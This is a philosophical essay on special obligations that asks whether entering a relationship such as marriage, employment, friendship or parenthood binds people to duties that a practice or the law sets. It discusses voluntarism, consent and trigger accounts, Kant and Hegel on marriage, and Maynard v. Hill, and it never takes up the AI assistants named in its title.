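# Choosing a Relationship Without Choosing Its Duties: Marriage, Friendship, Employment and AI Assistants

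## What does it mean to choose a relationship but not its duties?

A special obligation is a duty that someone owes to particular people because of a relationship with them or a past act such as a promise. Most people believe that spouses, friends, colleagues and siblings have special obligations to each other. Moral philosophers contrast special obligations with natural duties, which everyone owes to everyone, such as the duty to help a person in danger when helping is easy.

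Philosophers disagree about where special obligations come from. Some think that a person can acquire them only by choosing to. Others think that being someone's sister, or a citizen of some country, can be enough. On a hybrid view, a person chooses whether to enter a relationship, but a social practice or the law fixes what its members then owe each other. Marriage is an obvious candidate, because two people decide whether to marry but don't write the law of divorce.

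### Duties to everyone and duties to someone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* entry illustrates the contrast with two cases. Suppose a customer in a bar sees somebody slip poison into the drink of the stranger on the next stool. The customer must warn her because she is a person in danger, and anyone else who had seen the poison would have the same duty. This duty can look like a special obligation because perhaps nobody else is in a position to warn her, but sitting nearby only explains why the customer is able to help. Now suppose instead that the customer once promised to remind the woman, whenever she started to drink, that she had given up alcohol for Lent. The customer has a duty to remind her, partly because of the promise, but other people in the bar do not.

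Relationships seem to produce duties too, even when nobody has promised anything. In *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, Scheffler (1995) calls these "associative duties" and says that, very roughly, people ordinarily take them to require giving priority to those they have relationships with. On this view, a person should sacrifice more to help a brother than to help a stranger. If both need the same help and only one can have it, the brother may come first, sometimes even when the stranger's need is more urgent.

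These two kinds of priority make up loyalty, which means putting the other party's interests ahead of one's own and those of outsiders, within the limits of the relationship. Scheffler notes that it is much more controversial whether someone may harm a stranger or violate the stranger's property rights to get a brother something he badly needs. Loyalty also differs from one relationship to another (an athlete owes different things to her teammates and her family), and for most relationships Scheffler finds no detailed agreement about how far it goes. This is already a difficulty for hybrid views, because a practice can fix people's duties only as precisely as its participants agree about them.

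### The voluntarist objection

Voluntarism is the thesis that special obligations arise only from voluntary acts by the person who has them. It does not apply to natural duties, so a voluntarist can agree that the customer must warn the stranger about the poison, whether or not he ever agreed to help strangers.

The voluntarist objection, in Scheffler's statement of it, is that merely belonging to a group or standing in a relationship cannot give a person any duties at all. People do sometimes have special responsibilities to their associates, but only if they did something to incur them. Scheffler lists three acts that might count, each a fallback in case the one before it is missing:

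- explicitly accepting the responsibilities
- voluntarily entering the group or relationship
- voluntarily accepting the benefits of taking part

People in the same relationship may have made quite different choices about it and its duties. Suppose a sailing club requires each member to spend two weekends a year repairing boats. One member read the rule and signed it, so she accepted the duty itself. Another joined without asking about duties, so he chose membership but not this specific duty. A third member's parents enrolled her as a baby. She never chose to join, but she is now an adult and takes the boats out every summer.

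Hybrid views rely on voluntary entry, so their model case is the man who joined without asking. They satisfy the voluntarist on a literal reading of Scheffler's list, since no one acquires the duties without a voluntary act. It is less clear whether they address the worry behind the objection. Scheffler traces that worry to an ideal of freedom on which people shouldn't have to bear the burdens of social life against their will. Someone who agrees to a relationship but has no say over what it demands could end up with the sort of burden the voluntarist had in mind.

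Voluntarism also has trouble explaining duties in relationships that people don't choose. Siblings neither enter nor leave their relationship by choice, yet they are among the standard examples of people with special duties to each other. Many members of religious and national communities grow into them and can't remember a time before they belonged. A voluntarist must either deny that these people have special obligations or identify a voluntary act that gave rise to them. A hybrid view about marriage or employment can avoid the problem, but only because it is limited to relationships that people choose to enter and leaves siblings to another theory.

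Scheffler thinks the ideal of freedom and the duties it threatens both have real authority in ordinary moral thought, and he does not choose between them. He also considers a separate objection on behalf of outsiders, who lose out when insiders favour each other.

### Entry, content and force

Much of the disagreement becomes easier to follow once three questions about a duty come apart:

- **Entry.** Did the person choose to stand in the relationship? Entry can be one act, like signing a contract, or a series of acts over months.
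- **Content.** Who or what settled what the duty requires?
- **Force.** Why does the person really have to do it, as opposed to other people merely expecting it?

The answer to the content question is often a practice, meaning a shared, publicly recognised way of acting that assigns people positions and sets expectations for them. This is close to what Moreau means by an institution in *Morality and Role Obligations*, and she points out that institutions need no written rules. In her mother's large Greek family, for example, hosts had to put out the best of everything they owned and offer food again to guests who had declined it, even if the family would go short in the following days. When Moreau lived in Britain, she found that most families there considered such hosting excessive. So a person chooses to invite guests to dinner, but what a good host then does depends heavily on where the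 dinner takes place.

A practice can define duties without making them morally binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of neighbours who found the "West Side Reading Group" and declare that everyone in a certain part of town is a member and must attend meetings and recommend books. The group is harmless and its rules are clear, but a resident who stays at home doesn't seem to wrong anybody. A hybrid view can explain this by saying that the resident never entered the relationship. But entering a relationship can't fully explain why its duties bind either. The same article describes the commandant of a Nazi concentration camp, whose position came with definite expectations. Even if he volunteered for the post, he had no moral duty to meet them.

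So choosing a position with settled expectations is not always enough to bind someone to its duties. Philosophers disagree about what else is needed. For example, Valentini appeals to respect for other people's commitments, while *All Together Now* claims that morality requires a system of social institutions.

Some definitions settle two of the questions at once. A role obligation is a duty attached to a position in an institution, such as spouse, employee or doctor. The philosopher Michael Hardimon adds that the role's function determines what the duty is, and that the role also gives the duty its force. His examples include sister, a role people don't choose, as well as bus driver. Simmons (2000), who quotes and criticises Hardimon in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, contrasts this account with a very simple voluntarism, on which people have only the institutional duties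 they freely promised or contracted to perform. Read strictly, this voluntarism requires people to agree to the duties as well as enter the role voluntarily.

The table below answers the questions about entry and content for seven ordinary cases. It leaves out force, which is the disputed part.

| Case | Did the person choose to enter? | Who fixed the content? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promise | Yes, by promising | The person who made the promise |
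| Negotiated contract | Yes, by agreeing | Mostly the parties; the law fills gaps and sets limits |
| Marriage | Yes, by marrying | Law and custom, with some room for the couple |
| Friendship | Yes, but gradually | Custom in outline; the friends in much of the detail |
| Job | Yes, by taking it | Employment law, the employer and workplace custom, with some bargaining |
| Being a sibling | No | Mostly family custom |
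| Citizenship by birth | No | Mostly the state |

A hybrid view fits best where a person chose to enter a relationship but someone else set most of its duties. Marriage and employment look like good candidates. The view fits promises poorly because the person who promises decides what to promise. It also fits siblings and citizens by birth poorly, because they never chose to enter the relationship.

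Friendship is hard to classify, both by how people enter it and by what its duties are. Few friends could name the day they became friends, and Scheffler remarks that entering a friendship is a very different process from joining a club. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2011) entry calls commitments to friends "tacit", in contrast with the explicit commitment of a promise. One way to make sense of this is to count a series of acts as entry even if no single act (a shared lunch, a lift to the airport) had any moral significance. As for the duties, Moreau classifies friendship as an institution but sets it aside as anomalous because friends have so much discretion over what they owe each other.

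The rows without voluntary entry show that custom can decide who is in a relationship as well as what they owe. In some cultures, for example, biological cousins count as brothers and sisters. Citizenship shows that what a duty requires and why it binds people can have different sources. The state decides how much tax each citizen must pay, but Moreau, following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, suggests that part of the reason for paying is a general duty to help others, which would exist without any tax system and which paying tax is one way to fulfil.

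### Default and mandatory terms

The claim that the law "fixes" the content of a relationship can refer to default terms, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise, or to mandatory terms, which apply whatever they agree.

The New York State Senate's *Variation by Agreement*, a section of the state's commercial code, lets parties vary the effect of most of the code by agreement, but they may not disclaim the obligations of good faith, diligence, reasonableness and care. They may still agree on the standards for measuring whether someone has met those obligations, as long as the standards aren't manifestly unreasonable.

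A mandatory term can also restrict the parties in only one direction. Minimum-wage law stops an employer and a worker from agreeing on less than the minimum but lets them agree on more. *A Theory of Mandatory Rules*, an article in the Texas Law Review, gives minimum wages as an example of a rule about the substance of a deal. It distinguishes such rules from procedural ones, like disclosure duties, which regulate how people make the deal. The article conjectures that every area of law combines default and mandatory rules. If that is right, it is more useful to ask which terms of a job or a marriage the parties could have changed than to ask whether the law or the parties fix its content.

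Even when the law lets people change a term, they may not be able to do so in practice. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Autonomy Defaults in Contract Law* (2024) reports that parties leave most default rules in contract law in place most of the time. It also describes defaults as more or less "sticky", because people can contract around some easily and others only with substantial effort. A very sticky default may look much like a mandatory term to someone without a lawyer.

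Informal practices have no statutes, but Moreau argues that each role in them has a core of obligations so closely tied to it that nobody can deny having them and still keep the role. When King Lear refuses Cordelia a share of his kingdom, he says that he has no such daughter, rather than that she is his daughter and gets nothing. Lear is wrong about Cordelia, but on Moreau's reading he is right that he can't deny the obligation and still call her his daughter.

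Rejecting a core duty has different consequences in law and in informal roles. An employer who writes an illegally low wage into a contract still has an employee and owes her the legal minimum. Someone who rejects a core duty of an informal role either gives up the role or, if nobody can give it up, fails at it.

### Entering, picking a package, changing the terms and leaving

"Choosing a relationship" can refer to at least four freedoms: deciding whether to enter it, choosing among ready-made sets of terms, changing those terms, and leaving. A hybrid view requires only the first. The other three affect how much the person's choice covers.

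Dagan and Heller, in *The Choice Theory of Contracts*, think legal theorists have paid too much attention to bargaining over terms. When most people get married, start a new job or click "I accept", they pick a ready-made type of contract and at most make a few adjustments. Dagan and Heller conclude that the law should offer enough attractive types in each area of life. They also argue that mandatory terms can increase freedom, but only if people have other types to choose from, because stable terms let people know what they are choosing. *Mandatory Contract Law* (2010), which is about European consumer law, recommends a similar device it calls "options", where the parties choose from a set of alternatives but cannot alter any of them.

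Couples who choose covenant marriage, available in a few American states, enter a marriage whose terms the legislature has already written. Arkansas Courts' *Covenant Marriage Act 2001* explains that these couples agree to seek counselling if problems develop, and that they can divorce only for limited reasons. In Arizona, according to WomensLaw's *§ 25-901. Covenant marriage*, the couple declare that "our marriage will be bound by Arizona law on covenant marriages".

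Very few couples choose covenant marriage, perhaps because they don't want it or don't know about it. The ABA Journal reports 558 covenant marriages in Maricopa, Arizona, from 2020 to 2025, against 128,500 traditional ones, or about one for every 230. The figures don't show how many of the other couples compared the two types and how many simply took the usual one. All of the couples chose to marry, but only those who compared the types exercised much choice between them.

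Being free to leave a relationship is also separate from choosing to enter it. Covenant marriage, for example, restricts leaving for people who entered freely. Leaving also may not end every duty. Moreau describes an army officer who decides mid-campaign that the cause is unjust and that she ought to stop fighting. She can't just walk off, because the army has made her soldiers depend on her. Moreau thinks the officer must at least guide them to safety, do what she can to see that they have supplies, and explain her decision to them.

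## Why would entering bind someone to duties they did not write?

Defenders of hybrid views disagree about how a person's choice to enter a relationship contributes to her duties. Entering might be a way of agreeing to the duties. It might instead give her enough control over her situation to make the duties fair. Or it might only put her in a position whose duties apply to anyone in it.

Comparing two new employees helps to tell these explanations apart. Suppose a care home expects its night staff to stay awake to answer residents' calls. Ines takes a job there without knowing this, because the night staff at her last care home slept until an alarm rang. Tom knows what the home expects, but as he signs his contract he tells the manager that he will sleep anyway. Most people would probably say Tom has a duty to stay awake. They might be less sure about Ines, at least until somebody tells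 her what the home expects.

### Consent to the whole package

On the consent account, people agree to the duties of a role by taking the role:

1. People who freely consent to a set of duties have those duties.
2. A practice or the law attaches a set of duties to each role.
3. Anyone who freely takes on a role consents to the whole set.
4. So anyone who freely takes on a role has all of its duties, including those she had no part in writing.

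The philosopher Norman Daniels uses a similar argument to explain why doctors must treat patients even at some risk of infection. In a passage quoted in *How Do We Acquire Parental Responsibilities?* (Millum, 2008), he argues that new doctors can't tailor the profession's duties to their own wishes. They adopt "the whole package", which the profession and society have negotiated over time. Daniels adds the conditions that people must have real alternatives to a medical career and must generally understand the risks doctors face.

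Michael Hardimon's article "Role Obligations" (1994) describes a similar position as the "standard view". As Simmons reports it, this view holds that people acquire the duties of contractual roles by signing on for them, while duties attached to unchosen roles are very problematic, if they exist at all. Hardimon finds this misleading. He thinks people plainly do have unchosen duties to their families, and he proposes that an unchosen role can bind someone if she would accept it on reflection, because it is meaningful, rational or good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the goodness of the role would then explain by itself why the role binds her, and the imagined acceptance would add nothing.

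Hardimon also claims that the standard view leaves out an "absolutely vital factor" even for roles people choose. He most likely means identification with the role. A carer who identifies with her role gets up when a resident calls because that is what carers do, not because she remembers signing a contract. This seems true of many good carers, but it's less clear that identification explains why they have the duty. A jaded carer who no longer identifies with her job still has to answer the call.

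In a reply first published in 1996, Simmons defends a revised version of the standard view. His title, *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, suggests that on this version an institution's rules get any moral force they have from something outside the institution, such as a person's consent. Identification would then matter for motivation but would not create duties.

Even so, the consent account needs its third premise, which is doubtful. Someone can sign on for a role without promising to perform each of its duties, and Ines took the job without ever considering such a promise. People can consent to things they couldn't describe in detail, as most surgical patients do, so perhaps Ines consented to whatever the job normally involves. But if night staff elsewhere often sleep, and nobody told her that this home was different, it is hard to see how she agreed to stay awake. On the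 consent account, she probably acquires the duty only when she learns about it and keeps coming to work. Her mistake may not be unusual. According to PhilPeople's abstract of his article, Hardimon rejects the idea that role obligations are "transparent", which presumably means that people in a role can easily tell what it requires.

Tom is a harder case because he openly refused. Defenders of the consent account sometimes appeal to what the philosopher Peter Singer calls quasi-consent, where someone knowingly acts in a way that leads others to reasonably believe he has consented. Singer's example is a man who accepts drinks from people buying rounds, then protests when his turn comes that he never agreed to buy any. Millum gives the example of Juan, who raises his hand at $100 for a watercolour just to push up the price for the artist. Nobody else bids, and Juan owes the money.

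But unlike Juan and the drinker, Tom voiced his reservations, so the result depends on the manager's reply. If she tells him he can't have the job on those terms and he turns up for his shift anyway, he has arguably accepted hers. If she says "fine", they have agreed on a job without the duty. That seems wrong, because the residents still need someone awake and haven't agreed to anything. Millum makes a similar point about parents, who can negotiate how to divide their responsibilities but can't cancel them, because they owe them to others as well as each other.

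Treating Tom's knowledge as agreement also raises a more general problem. One defence of abortion says that contraceptive precautions free women from responsibility for a fetus, and Brake asks in *Procreative Ethics* whether they also free men from responsibility for a child. In a passage that Millum quotes, she denies that a man who tried to avoid pregnancy tacitly consented to fatherhood just because he knew it could happen. She argues that consent requires more than foresight. If she is right, anyone who thinks Tom has a duty to stay awake needs an explanation that doesn't depend on his agreement.

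### How much choice does a duty require?

Owens (2012), in *Shaping the Normative Landscape*, begins with duties that depend on choice, and these need not be duties that anyone agreed to. Bennett (2015), in *A Review of David Owens, Shaping the Normative Landscape*, summarises his view as a scale:

- **Degree 0.** The duty does not depend on choice.
- **Degree 1.** It is fair to impose the duty on someone only if he chose to put himself in the situation. Bennett's examples include duties of reciprocity.
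- **Degree 2.** Someone has the duty only if he knew that what he was doing would give it to him.
- **Degree 3.** Someone creates the duty by intentionally communicating that he is hereby creating it, as he does when he makes a promise.

Degree 2 is the interesting one for hybrid views, because it requires knowledge without requiring any intention to take on the duty. It suggests this argument:

1. A practice can fairly give someone a duty if he had as much choice as that kind of duty requires.
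2. Many duties in relationships require only that the person knowingly did something that brings the duty with it.
3. People who marry, make friends or take jobs usually know roughly which duties this brings.
4. So a practice can fairly give them those duties, even though they neither wrote nor intended them.

Bennett's summary does not cover marriage or employment, but both are fairly easy to place on the scale if we place each duty separately. A wedding is a public declaration, so becoming a spouse looks like degree 3, as does signing an employment contract. However, a couple who marry do not declare most of the duties the law will then impose on them. Friendship has no such declaration and probably fits best at degree 2, because Owens thinks its duties serve people's interest in controlling what they owe each other, and people can hardly control duties they don't know they are acquiring.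 The table gives one plausible placement, leaving out degree 0 because everyone has those duties anyway.

| Choice required | Marriage | Employment | Friendship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Degree 3: declaring it | Keeping a personal vow | Working the agreed hours | Helping with a move, after promising to |
| Degree 2: knowing about it | Caring for a spouse who falls ill | Following reasonable instructions | Keeping a confidence |
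| Degree 1: choosing the situation | Sharing a debt under a law the couple never looked up | Obeying a safety rule that nobody mentioned | Returning favours |

Tom's announcement makes no difference at degree 2, where it is enough that he knew taking the job would bring the duty. It would matter only at degree 3, where the duty depends on what he communicates. Ines has had the duty to stay awake since she started if it belongs at degree 1, but she lacks it until she finds out about it if it belongs at degree 2. The scale doesn't determine where a duty belongs, so a defender needs an independent reason for placing it at one degree rather than another.

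Millum's own theory falls between degrees 1 and 2. He calls it a conventional-acts account, because people acquire parental duties by doing things that their community understands as taking them on. A person takes on a responsibility by some act if and only if:

- she knows, or should know, that she is performing the act
- she is not under undue pressure to perform it
- the act is intentional under some description
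- her moral community understands the act as taking on the responsibility
- she knew, or should have known, that the community understands it this way

Under a "should have known" standard, Ines has the duty despite her mistake if a careful new employee would have asked about sleeping, but not if nobody could have expected her to ask. This seems closer to what most people would say than strictly requiring knowledge or not requiring it at all.

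Millum also denies that private plans can cancel a duty. He imagines a mother, Daphne, who meant from the start to try a year of parenting and then leave to do relief work in a refugee camp. She never had a commitment to eighteen years of care, but she still has to go on caring for her son. He thinks a parent couldn't escape the duty by publicly announcing that she was going to stop, either.

The conditions about knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though. Tom can know that taking the job will give him a duty only if taking it does give him one. So his knowledge may be necessary for the duty, but something else has to create the duty.

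Owens argues that people have an interest in being able to bind themselves and each other. Taylor (2013), reviewing Owens's book *Shaping the Normative Landscape*, explains that this differs from an interest in how others behave. For example, a woman who wants her friends to be loyal may also want it to be true that they would wrong her by being disloyal, and that she could then appropriately blame them. Owens calls this a normative interest. He thinks that part of what people want from friendship is to have others bound to them and to be bound in return. They can only have this where a practice of recognising such bonds exists, and once it exists, the practice creates duties for everyone in the group.

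Owens introduces normative interests partly to explain what he calls bare wronging, where someone wrongs another person without harming any interest. Bennett describes Owens's example of an anthropologist who promises not to photograph a man who fears that a photograph would take his soul. The anthropologist later photographs the sleeping man, and nobody ever finds out. He seems to have wronged the man, although the photograph did no harm. To explain this, Owens argues that people benefit from having the power to make such acts wrong, even if a particular use of that power benefits nobody.

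This would explain why a hybrid view is more than an account of useful rules. A spouse may want her partner to be bound to her, not merely likely to help. This explanation is less convincing for Tom, since the residents mainly want someone to come when they call. Bennett also raises a difficulty about people who outwardly promise but insist that they never wanted an obligation. There is plenty to be said for holding them to it when that would protect someone else's interests. Otherwise, it is not obvious why a general interest in having the power should bind an unwilling person.

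Taylor suspects that practices explain much of what Owens uses normative interests to explain. To follow a practice partly because others do, people must be able to see whether others are following it, and they can learn its rules only from fairly regular behaviour. The rules therefore have to be coarse, so they will sometimes apply where following them helps nobody. Taylor borrows Owens's example of a father who has lost interest in his grown-up children, and adds that the children don't care whether he keeps in touch. He still has a father's duty to do so, because the practice of fatherhood generally serves important interests and can't make an exception for every unusual family. On this explanation, the duty binds him because of what the practice does for people, whether or not anyone has a special interest in being bound.

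### Entry as a trigger

If the practice supplies the force, a person's choice may do no more than put her within its reach:

1. Some practices do valuable work by giving duties to people in certain positions.
2. Because the work is valuable, people in those positions have a moral duty to do their part.
3. A person comes to be in such a position by entering the relationship.
4. So anyone who enters has the duties. Her entry explains why she has them and a stranger does not, but it doesn't explain why they bind.

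Moreau gives several examples that fit this pattern, although she doesn't think one explanation covers every role. In some, the role makes a general duty specific. Everyone ought to show gratitude for help, and universities have conventions about how a student should thank a professor for writing recommendation letters. Those conventions allow a moderately priced bottle of wine but not a 1959 Dom Pérignon. In others, the role creates the need for the duty, as it does for the army officer whose soldiers depend on her. Moreau also argues that the value of being bound can't explain every role, which counts against extending Owens's idea to all of them.

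Tom and Ines are both in a position like the officer's. The residents have gone to bed relying on whoever is on duty, so both have to stay awake. Ines's ignorance may excuse her if she falls asleep, but it doesn't remove the duty. Tom's speech to the manager doesn't change his duty unless she finds someone else for the night. The trigger account also explains why the manager couldn't simply release him, which the consent account had difficulty explaining.

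The trigger account's weakness is that it seems to make choice matter too little. Suppose that the manager locks a visiting plumber in the building overnight and tells him he is the night carer. The residents depend on him just as much as they would on Tom. He ought to help if he hears someone in distress, as anyone should, but surely he may go to sleep and doesn't have to come back for tomorrow's shift. A defender of the trigger account has to say that only voluntary entry counts, and the value of the practice doesn't obviously explain why. One possible answer is that a practice is worse if it conscripts people. But then the defender is relying on the importance of choice after all, and still has to answer Owens's question about how much choice a duty requires.

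### Parents who choose the role and parents who don't

Philosophers have argued about this most thoroughly in the case of parenthood. Brake's chapter "Willing Parents" (2010) defends an explicitly hybrid view. According to Sakamoto's *Voluntariness as the Moral Basis of Parental Obligations*, Brake holds that people acquire parental duties by voluntarily taking on the role of parent, while social and legal institutions determine what the role requires and how someone takes it on. Porter's *The Moral Status of Babies and Our Obligations to Them* (2012) quotes Brake's description of a typical case, in which a woman tacitly accepts the role by deciding against abortion, getting prenatal care, buying baby clothes and taking the infant home. None of these acts needs to be a promise.

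For Brake, however, entry is more than a trigger. She requires a voluntary act because duties limit people's liberty, and she thinks only a person's own choice or wrongdoing can justify this. So on her view the practice supplies the content of a parent's duties, and choice is essential to their force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* entry gives a purer example of a trigger. When the law makes someone a child's legal parent, she may acquire moral duties because people generally ought to obey the law, or because she is now the person best placed to raise the child.

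Brake's main opponents defend a causal account, on which people owe care to a child because they caused the child to exist. *What Is the Libertarian Theory of Parental Obligations* (2026) gives a libertarian version that bases enforceable parental duties on the creation of peril. The causal account can explain why a man who carelessly fathers a child owes the child care even if he never takes on the role of parent. Brake has to say that such a man has no parental duties.

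She does think people can blame him on other grounds. He has a general duty to rescue a helpless infant, and he may have harmed the mother by exposing her to an unwanted pregnancy. The state may also have good reasons to make him pay child support, because single mothers and their children are especially vulnerable. Porter replies that this misplaces the blame, since the man seems to have wronged the child. If his only duty were to rescue, the nurses in the maternity ward would often be better placed to fulfill it. And if he has no special tie to the child, it is unclear why the state should charge him rather than, for instance, every adult man. These replies are strong, and they show that a hybrid view of parenthood has a serious drawback.

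Brake has two objections to the causal account. The first is that it explains too few of parents' duties. If parents only had to make up for bringing a needy person into existence, they would owe the child only a minimally decent life and the ability to eventually meet her own needs. But most people think parents also owe their children love and years of close involvement. Her second objection is that societies disagree about who a child's parents are. In some matrilineal societies the mother's brother helps to raise the child and the biological father does not, so the biological facts can't settle who has a parent's duties.

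Porter tries to keep the causal account by changing its rationale. She compares creating a child to ordering for a friend, Susan, who has left a restaurant table to take an urgent call. Ordering for Susan is fine, but only if Porter does her best to choose well, so she can't order lobster if Susan is allergic to shellfish. Similarly, people who create a child have chosen existence for someone who couldn't be asked, and they have to do what they can to make it a good choice. Porter calls this "maker obligation". Makers must ensure that somebody raises the child well, and must do it themselves if nobody else will. Those who take on the role of parent have a further duty to care for the child actively.

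Dividing the role this way leaves room for a hybrid view of parents, because custom can still shape who takes on the role and what it involves. But Brake can't accept the maker's duty, because it applies to people who never took on the role. Other voluntarists may not have to reject it, since most people who create a child do so by some voluntary act. In *Willing Mothers*, Kennedy argues that artificial wombs and other new reproductive technologies threaten the natural link between procreation and parenthood, and that only a voluntarist account of parenthood may survive this.

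Hybrid views of parenthood can also disagree about what counts as entry. In Millum's example, Loretta becomes pregnant by Gaston even though he used a condom and she was on the pill. He offers to pay for an abortion and tells her he won't support a child, but she decides to have the baby. Brake's theory implies that Gaston has not become a parent in the moral sense. Millum concludes that he has, because people in the United States, Britain and Canada generally understand sex as taking on responsibility for any child that results, and Gaston knew or should have known this.

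So a community's conventions may decide which acts count as entry as well as which duties follow. This makes entry less free than it first appears. Millum points out that Gaston could have abstained, or had a willing partner agree beforehand to release him from responsibility. These options matter a great deal to Millum's argument because he accepts that people don't take on a duty through an act they could avoid only by bearing an unacceptable burden.

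Entry can also be unclear because some people may be partway into a relationship before they have made any choice about it. Sakamoto, who agrees with Brake in principle, argues that pregnancy and daily care change people in ways they didn't choose, so a pregnant woman deciding what to do has already changed. She cites the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, who thinks that many responsibilities are neither coerced nor voluntarily chosen.

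### Is a hybrid view just voluntarism?

A critic can turn the disagreement between the consent account and its rivals into a dilemma for every hybrid view:

1. Entering a relationship either is consent to its duties or it isn't.
2. If it is, the hybrid view is ordinary voluntarism, and the practice just supplies the wording of what people agree to.
3. If it isn't, people have not chosen their duties, and the voluntarist objection still applies.
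4. So a hybrid view is either nothing new or no answer to the objection.

A defender can resist the second premise by accepting that the view is voluntarist but denying that it is an ordinary form of voluntarism, because the practice does more than supply the wording of a promise. Someone who makes a promise decides what to promise, and the person who receives it can release her. But a new doctor can't rewrite the duties of medicine, and the manager of the care home can't release Tom on the residents' behalf. The duties of a role can also change after people enter it. Daniels argues that doctors who trained before HIV appeared still accepted the risk of treating patients who had it, because they knew that new infections were possible.

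However, this reply makes the view depend on what people could foresee. Doctors plausibly accepted the risk of some new infection, but it is much less plausible that they accepted any duty the profession might later invent. The more unexpected a duty is, the less their original consent can explain why it binds them.

The third premise looks weaker. Scheffler traces the voluntarist objection to a fear of bearing social burdens against one's will, and Hardimon compares it to horror at impressment, the old practice of seizing men to serve in the navy. A sailor who reads a ship's rules before signing on is in a different position because he could have stayed ashore, even though he didn't write the rules and may dislike several of them. Even if signing on was not consent to each rule, it gave him most of the protection the voluntarist wanted.

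A voluntarist who finds this protection insufficient might require people to choose the duties themselves, but promises have trouble meeting that standard too. Nobody chooses the rule that people must keep their promises, and Bennett argues that promises bind only where people already have reasons to keep their word. Promises also have content that nobody explicitly chose. Someone who promises to deliver a television has to deliver it in one piece, even if neither person mentioned this. A strict voluntarist who rejects all unchosen content would therefore have to reject many ordinary promises. A more moderate one has to say how much unchosen content is too much, and might well accept the duties of a job or a marriage whose main terms are common knowledge.

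This makes the disagreement mostly one of degree, and it answers the dilemma, because a hybrid view can require that people choose a relationship without requiring that they choose its duties. But both replies work only for duties that the person knew or should have known about and could reasonably have avoided. They work for Tom, but not for Ines if she had no reason to ask about sleeping.

If Ines has a duty anyway, it must come from the residents' need for her. A voluntarist can partly accept this. Ines has a natural duty to help, as did the customer who saw the poison, so she must go to a resident she hears calling. But that duty doesn't require her to stay awake and listen. A defender of the hybrid view who thinks she must do so needs the stronger claim that taking the job was enough to bind her, even though she had no way of knowing what it involved.

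## Who decides what spouses owe each other?

Marriage is a clear example of a relationship that people choose without choosing all its duties. Both spouses must consent to marry, but the law gives them duties that weren't part of their vows.

Those are legal duties, which a court will enforce or attach consequences to. Spouses also have moral duties, many of which aren't legal duties. A court can order a husband to support his wife, but it won't order him to listen when she talks about her day. A hybrid view could therefore be right about the legal duties of marriage and wrong about the moral ones, or the other way round.

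### Kant and Hegel on the marriage contract

Kant thought that couples have no discretion over the basic terms of marriage. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he defines marriage as the union of two people of different sexes for lifelong possession of each other's sexual attributes. The definition sounds cold, but his argument for it is about respect for persons:

1. In sex, each person lets the other use his or her body for enjoyment.
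2. People who let someone use them like this make themselves into things, which violates the right of humanity in their own person.
3. They can avoid this only if each acquires the other as a whole person and on equal terms, because each then gets himself or herself back.
4. Only a lifelong, exclusive and equal marriage achieves this.
5. So a couple who want a sexual relationship must marry, and must do so on those terms.

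Kant concludes that an agreement to hire someone for a single night binds neither person. He also rejects marriages in which a spouse of lower rank doesn't share the other's position. He allows spouses to give up the use of some of their property, but only by a separate contract.

For Kant these are duties of right, which a state may enforce. But he thinks reason fixes them, not the customs of any society, which is a stronger claim than a hybrid view needs. His view is also hard to accept now, because few people believe that unmarried couples turn themselves into things. In *A Kantian Conception of Rightful Sexual Relations*, Varden (2021) defends a revised position on which only a lack of consent can make a sexual act legally wrong. She argues that enforceable claims in this area are fully justified only if a public authority determines and enforces them. This is much closer to a hybrid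 view, because a liberal democratic state then settles what those claims are.

The part of Kant's own argument that still holds is probably the idea that nobody can validly agree to count as less than a person. This idea would justify mandatory terms that protect each spouse's equal standing, but not a particular rule for dividing a pension.

Hegel, in the *Philosophy of Right* (1821), complains that Kant degrades marriage to a contract for mutual use. This is a little unfair, since Kant also denied that couples could write their own terms. But Hegel also objects to treating marriage as any sort of contract. The parties to a contract remain separate individuals, each with something to trade. Spouses consent to give up that separateness and become, in Hegel's phrase, "one person". So marriage begins in a contract, but one made "to transcend the standpoint of contract". On this view, a wife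 who sits up two nights with her sick husband because she owes him two nights from last winter is still treating the marriage as a contract.

Hegel connects this idea with several claims about how people marry and divorce:

- A private agreement doesn't complete a marriage. The couple have to declare their consent solemnly, and their family and community have to recognise it.
- Spouses can't dissolve a marriage at will. A church or a court must first find that they are totally estranged.
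- Property settlements are provisions for death or divorce, and the shared life of the marriage doesn't depend on them.

He also holds that people have an ethical duty to marry, although nobody may compel them to. This leaves them less choice about entering marriage than most hybrid views assume.

Hegel's argument gives spouses a good reason not to bargain like traders, but it doesn't show that the state should settle what they owe each other. Spouses who don't count favours still have to decide where to live and whose work comes first, and they could decide by talking. Hegel also made the husband head of the family, so some of what he presents as the nature of marriage looks more like the custom of his time.

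### What the law adds once a couple have married

American judges reached a similar position in a dispute about land. David and Lydia Maynard married in Vermont in 1828. In 1850 he left her and their two children in Ohio and set out for California, promising to return or send for them within two years. He settled in the Oregon Territory instead and claimed 640 acres there as a married man. In December 1852 the territorial legislature passed a one-sentence act dissolving the marriage. By the time Lydia learned of it the following July, he had married someone else. After David and Lydia died, their children sued for a share of the land, arguing that the divorce was void.

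The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the children in *Maynard v. Hill* (1888). It reasoned that legislatures had long granted divorces, and held that this one was valid even though Lydia had no notice of it. She also had no claim to the land, because when the marriage ended David had not completed the four years of residence required to make it his. The children also argued that the divorce violated the rule against laws that impair contracts, but the court replied that marriage is not a contract in the sense that rule covers.

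Justice Field wrote that a marriage can't exist unless both people agree to it, but that once they have married, "the law steps in and holds the parties to various obligations and liabilities". The parties to most contracts can change them or release each other, but Field thought spouses could not. He quoted an earlier opinion from Maine, *Adams v. Palmer*, according to which the couple's contract only establishes the marriage, and the law determines their rights within it "from time to time".

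This case is a slightly odd standard authority for the idea that spouses can't change their own marriage, because David Maynard got out of his, and Field assumed that the legislature had acted at David's request. Lydia is a better example of someone who chose to marry and then had no control over the marriage. Field thought that David's conduct deserved "the strongest reprobation", but held that it had no bearing on what the legislature could do. David's legal duties as her husband ended in 1852, but it is hard to believe that the legislature's act also cancelled what he morally owed to a family he had promised to send for.

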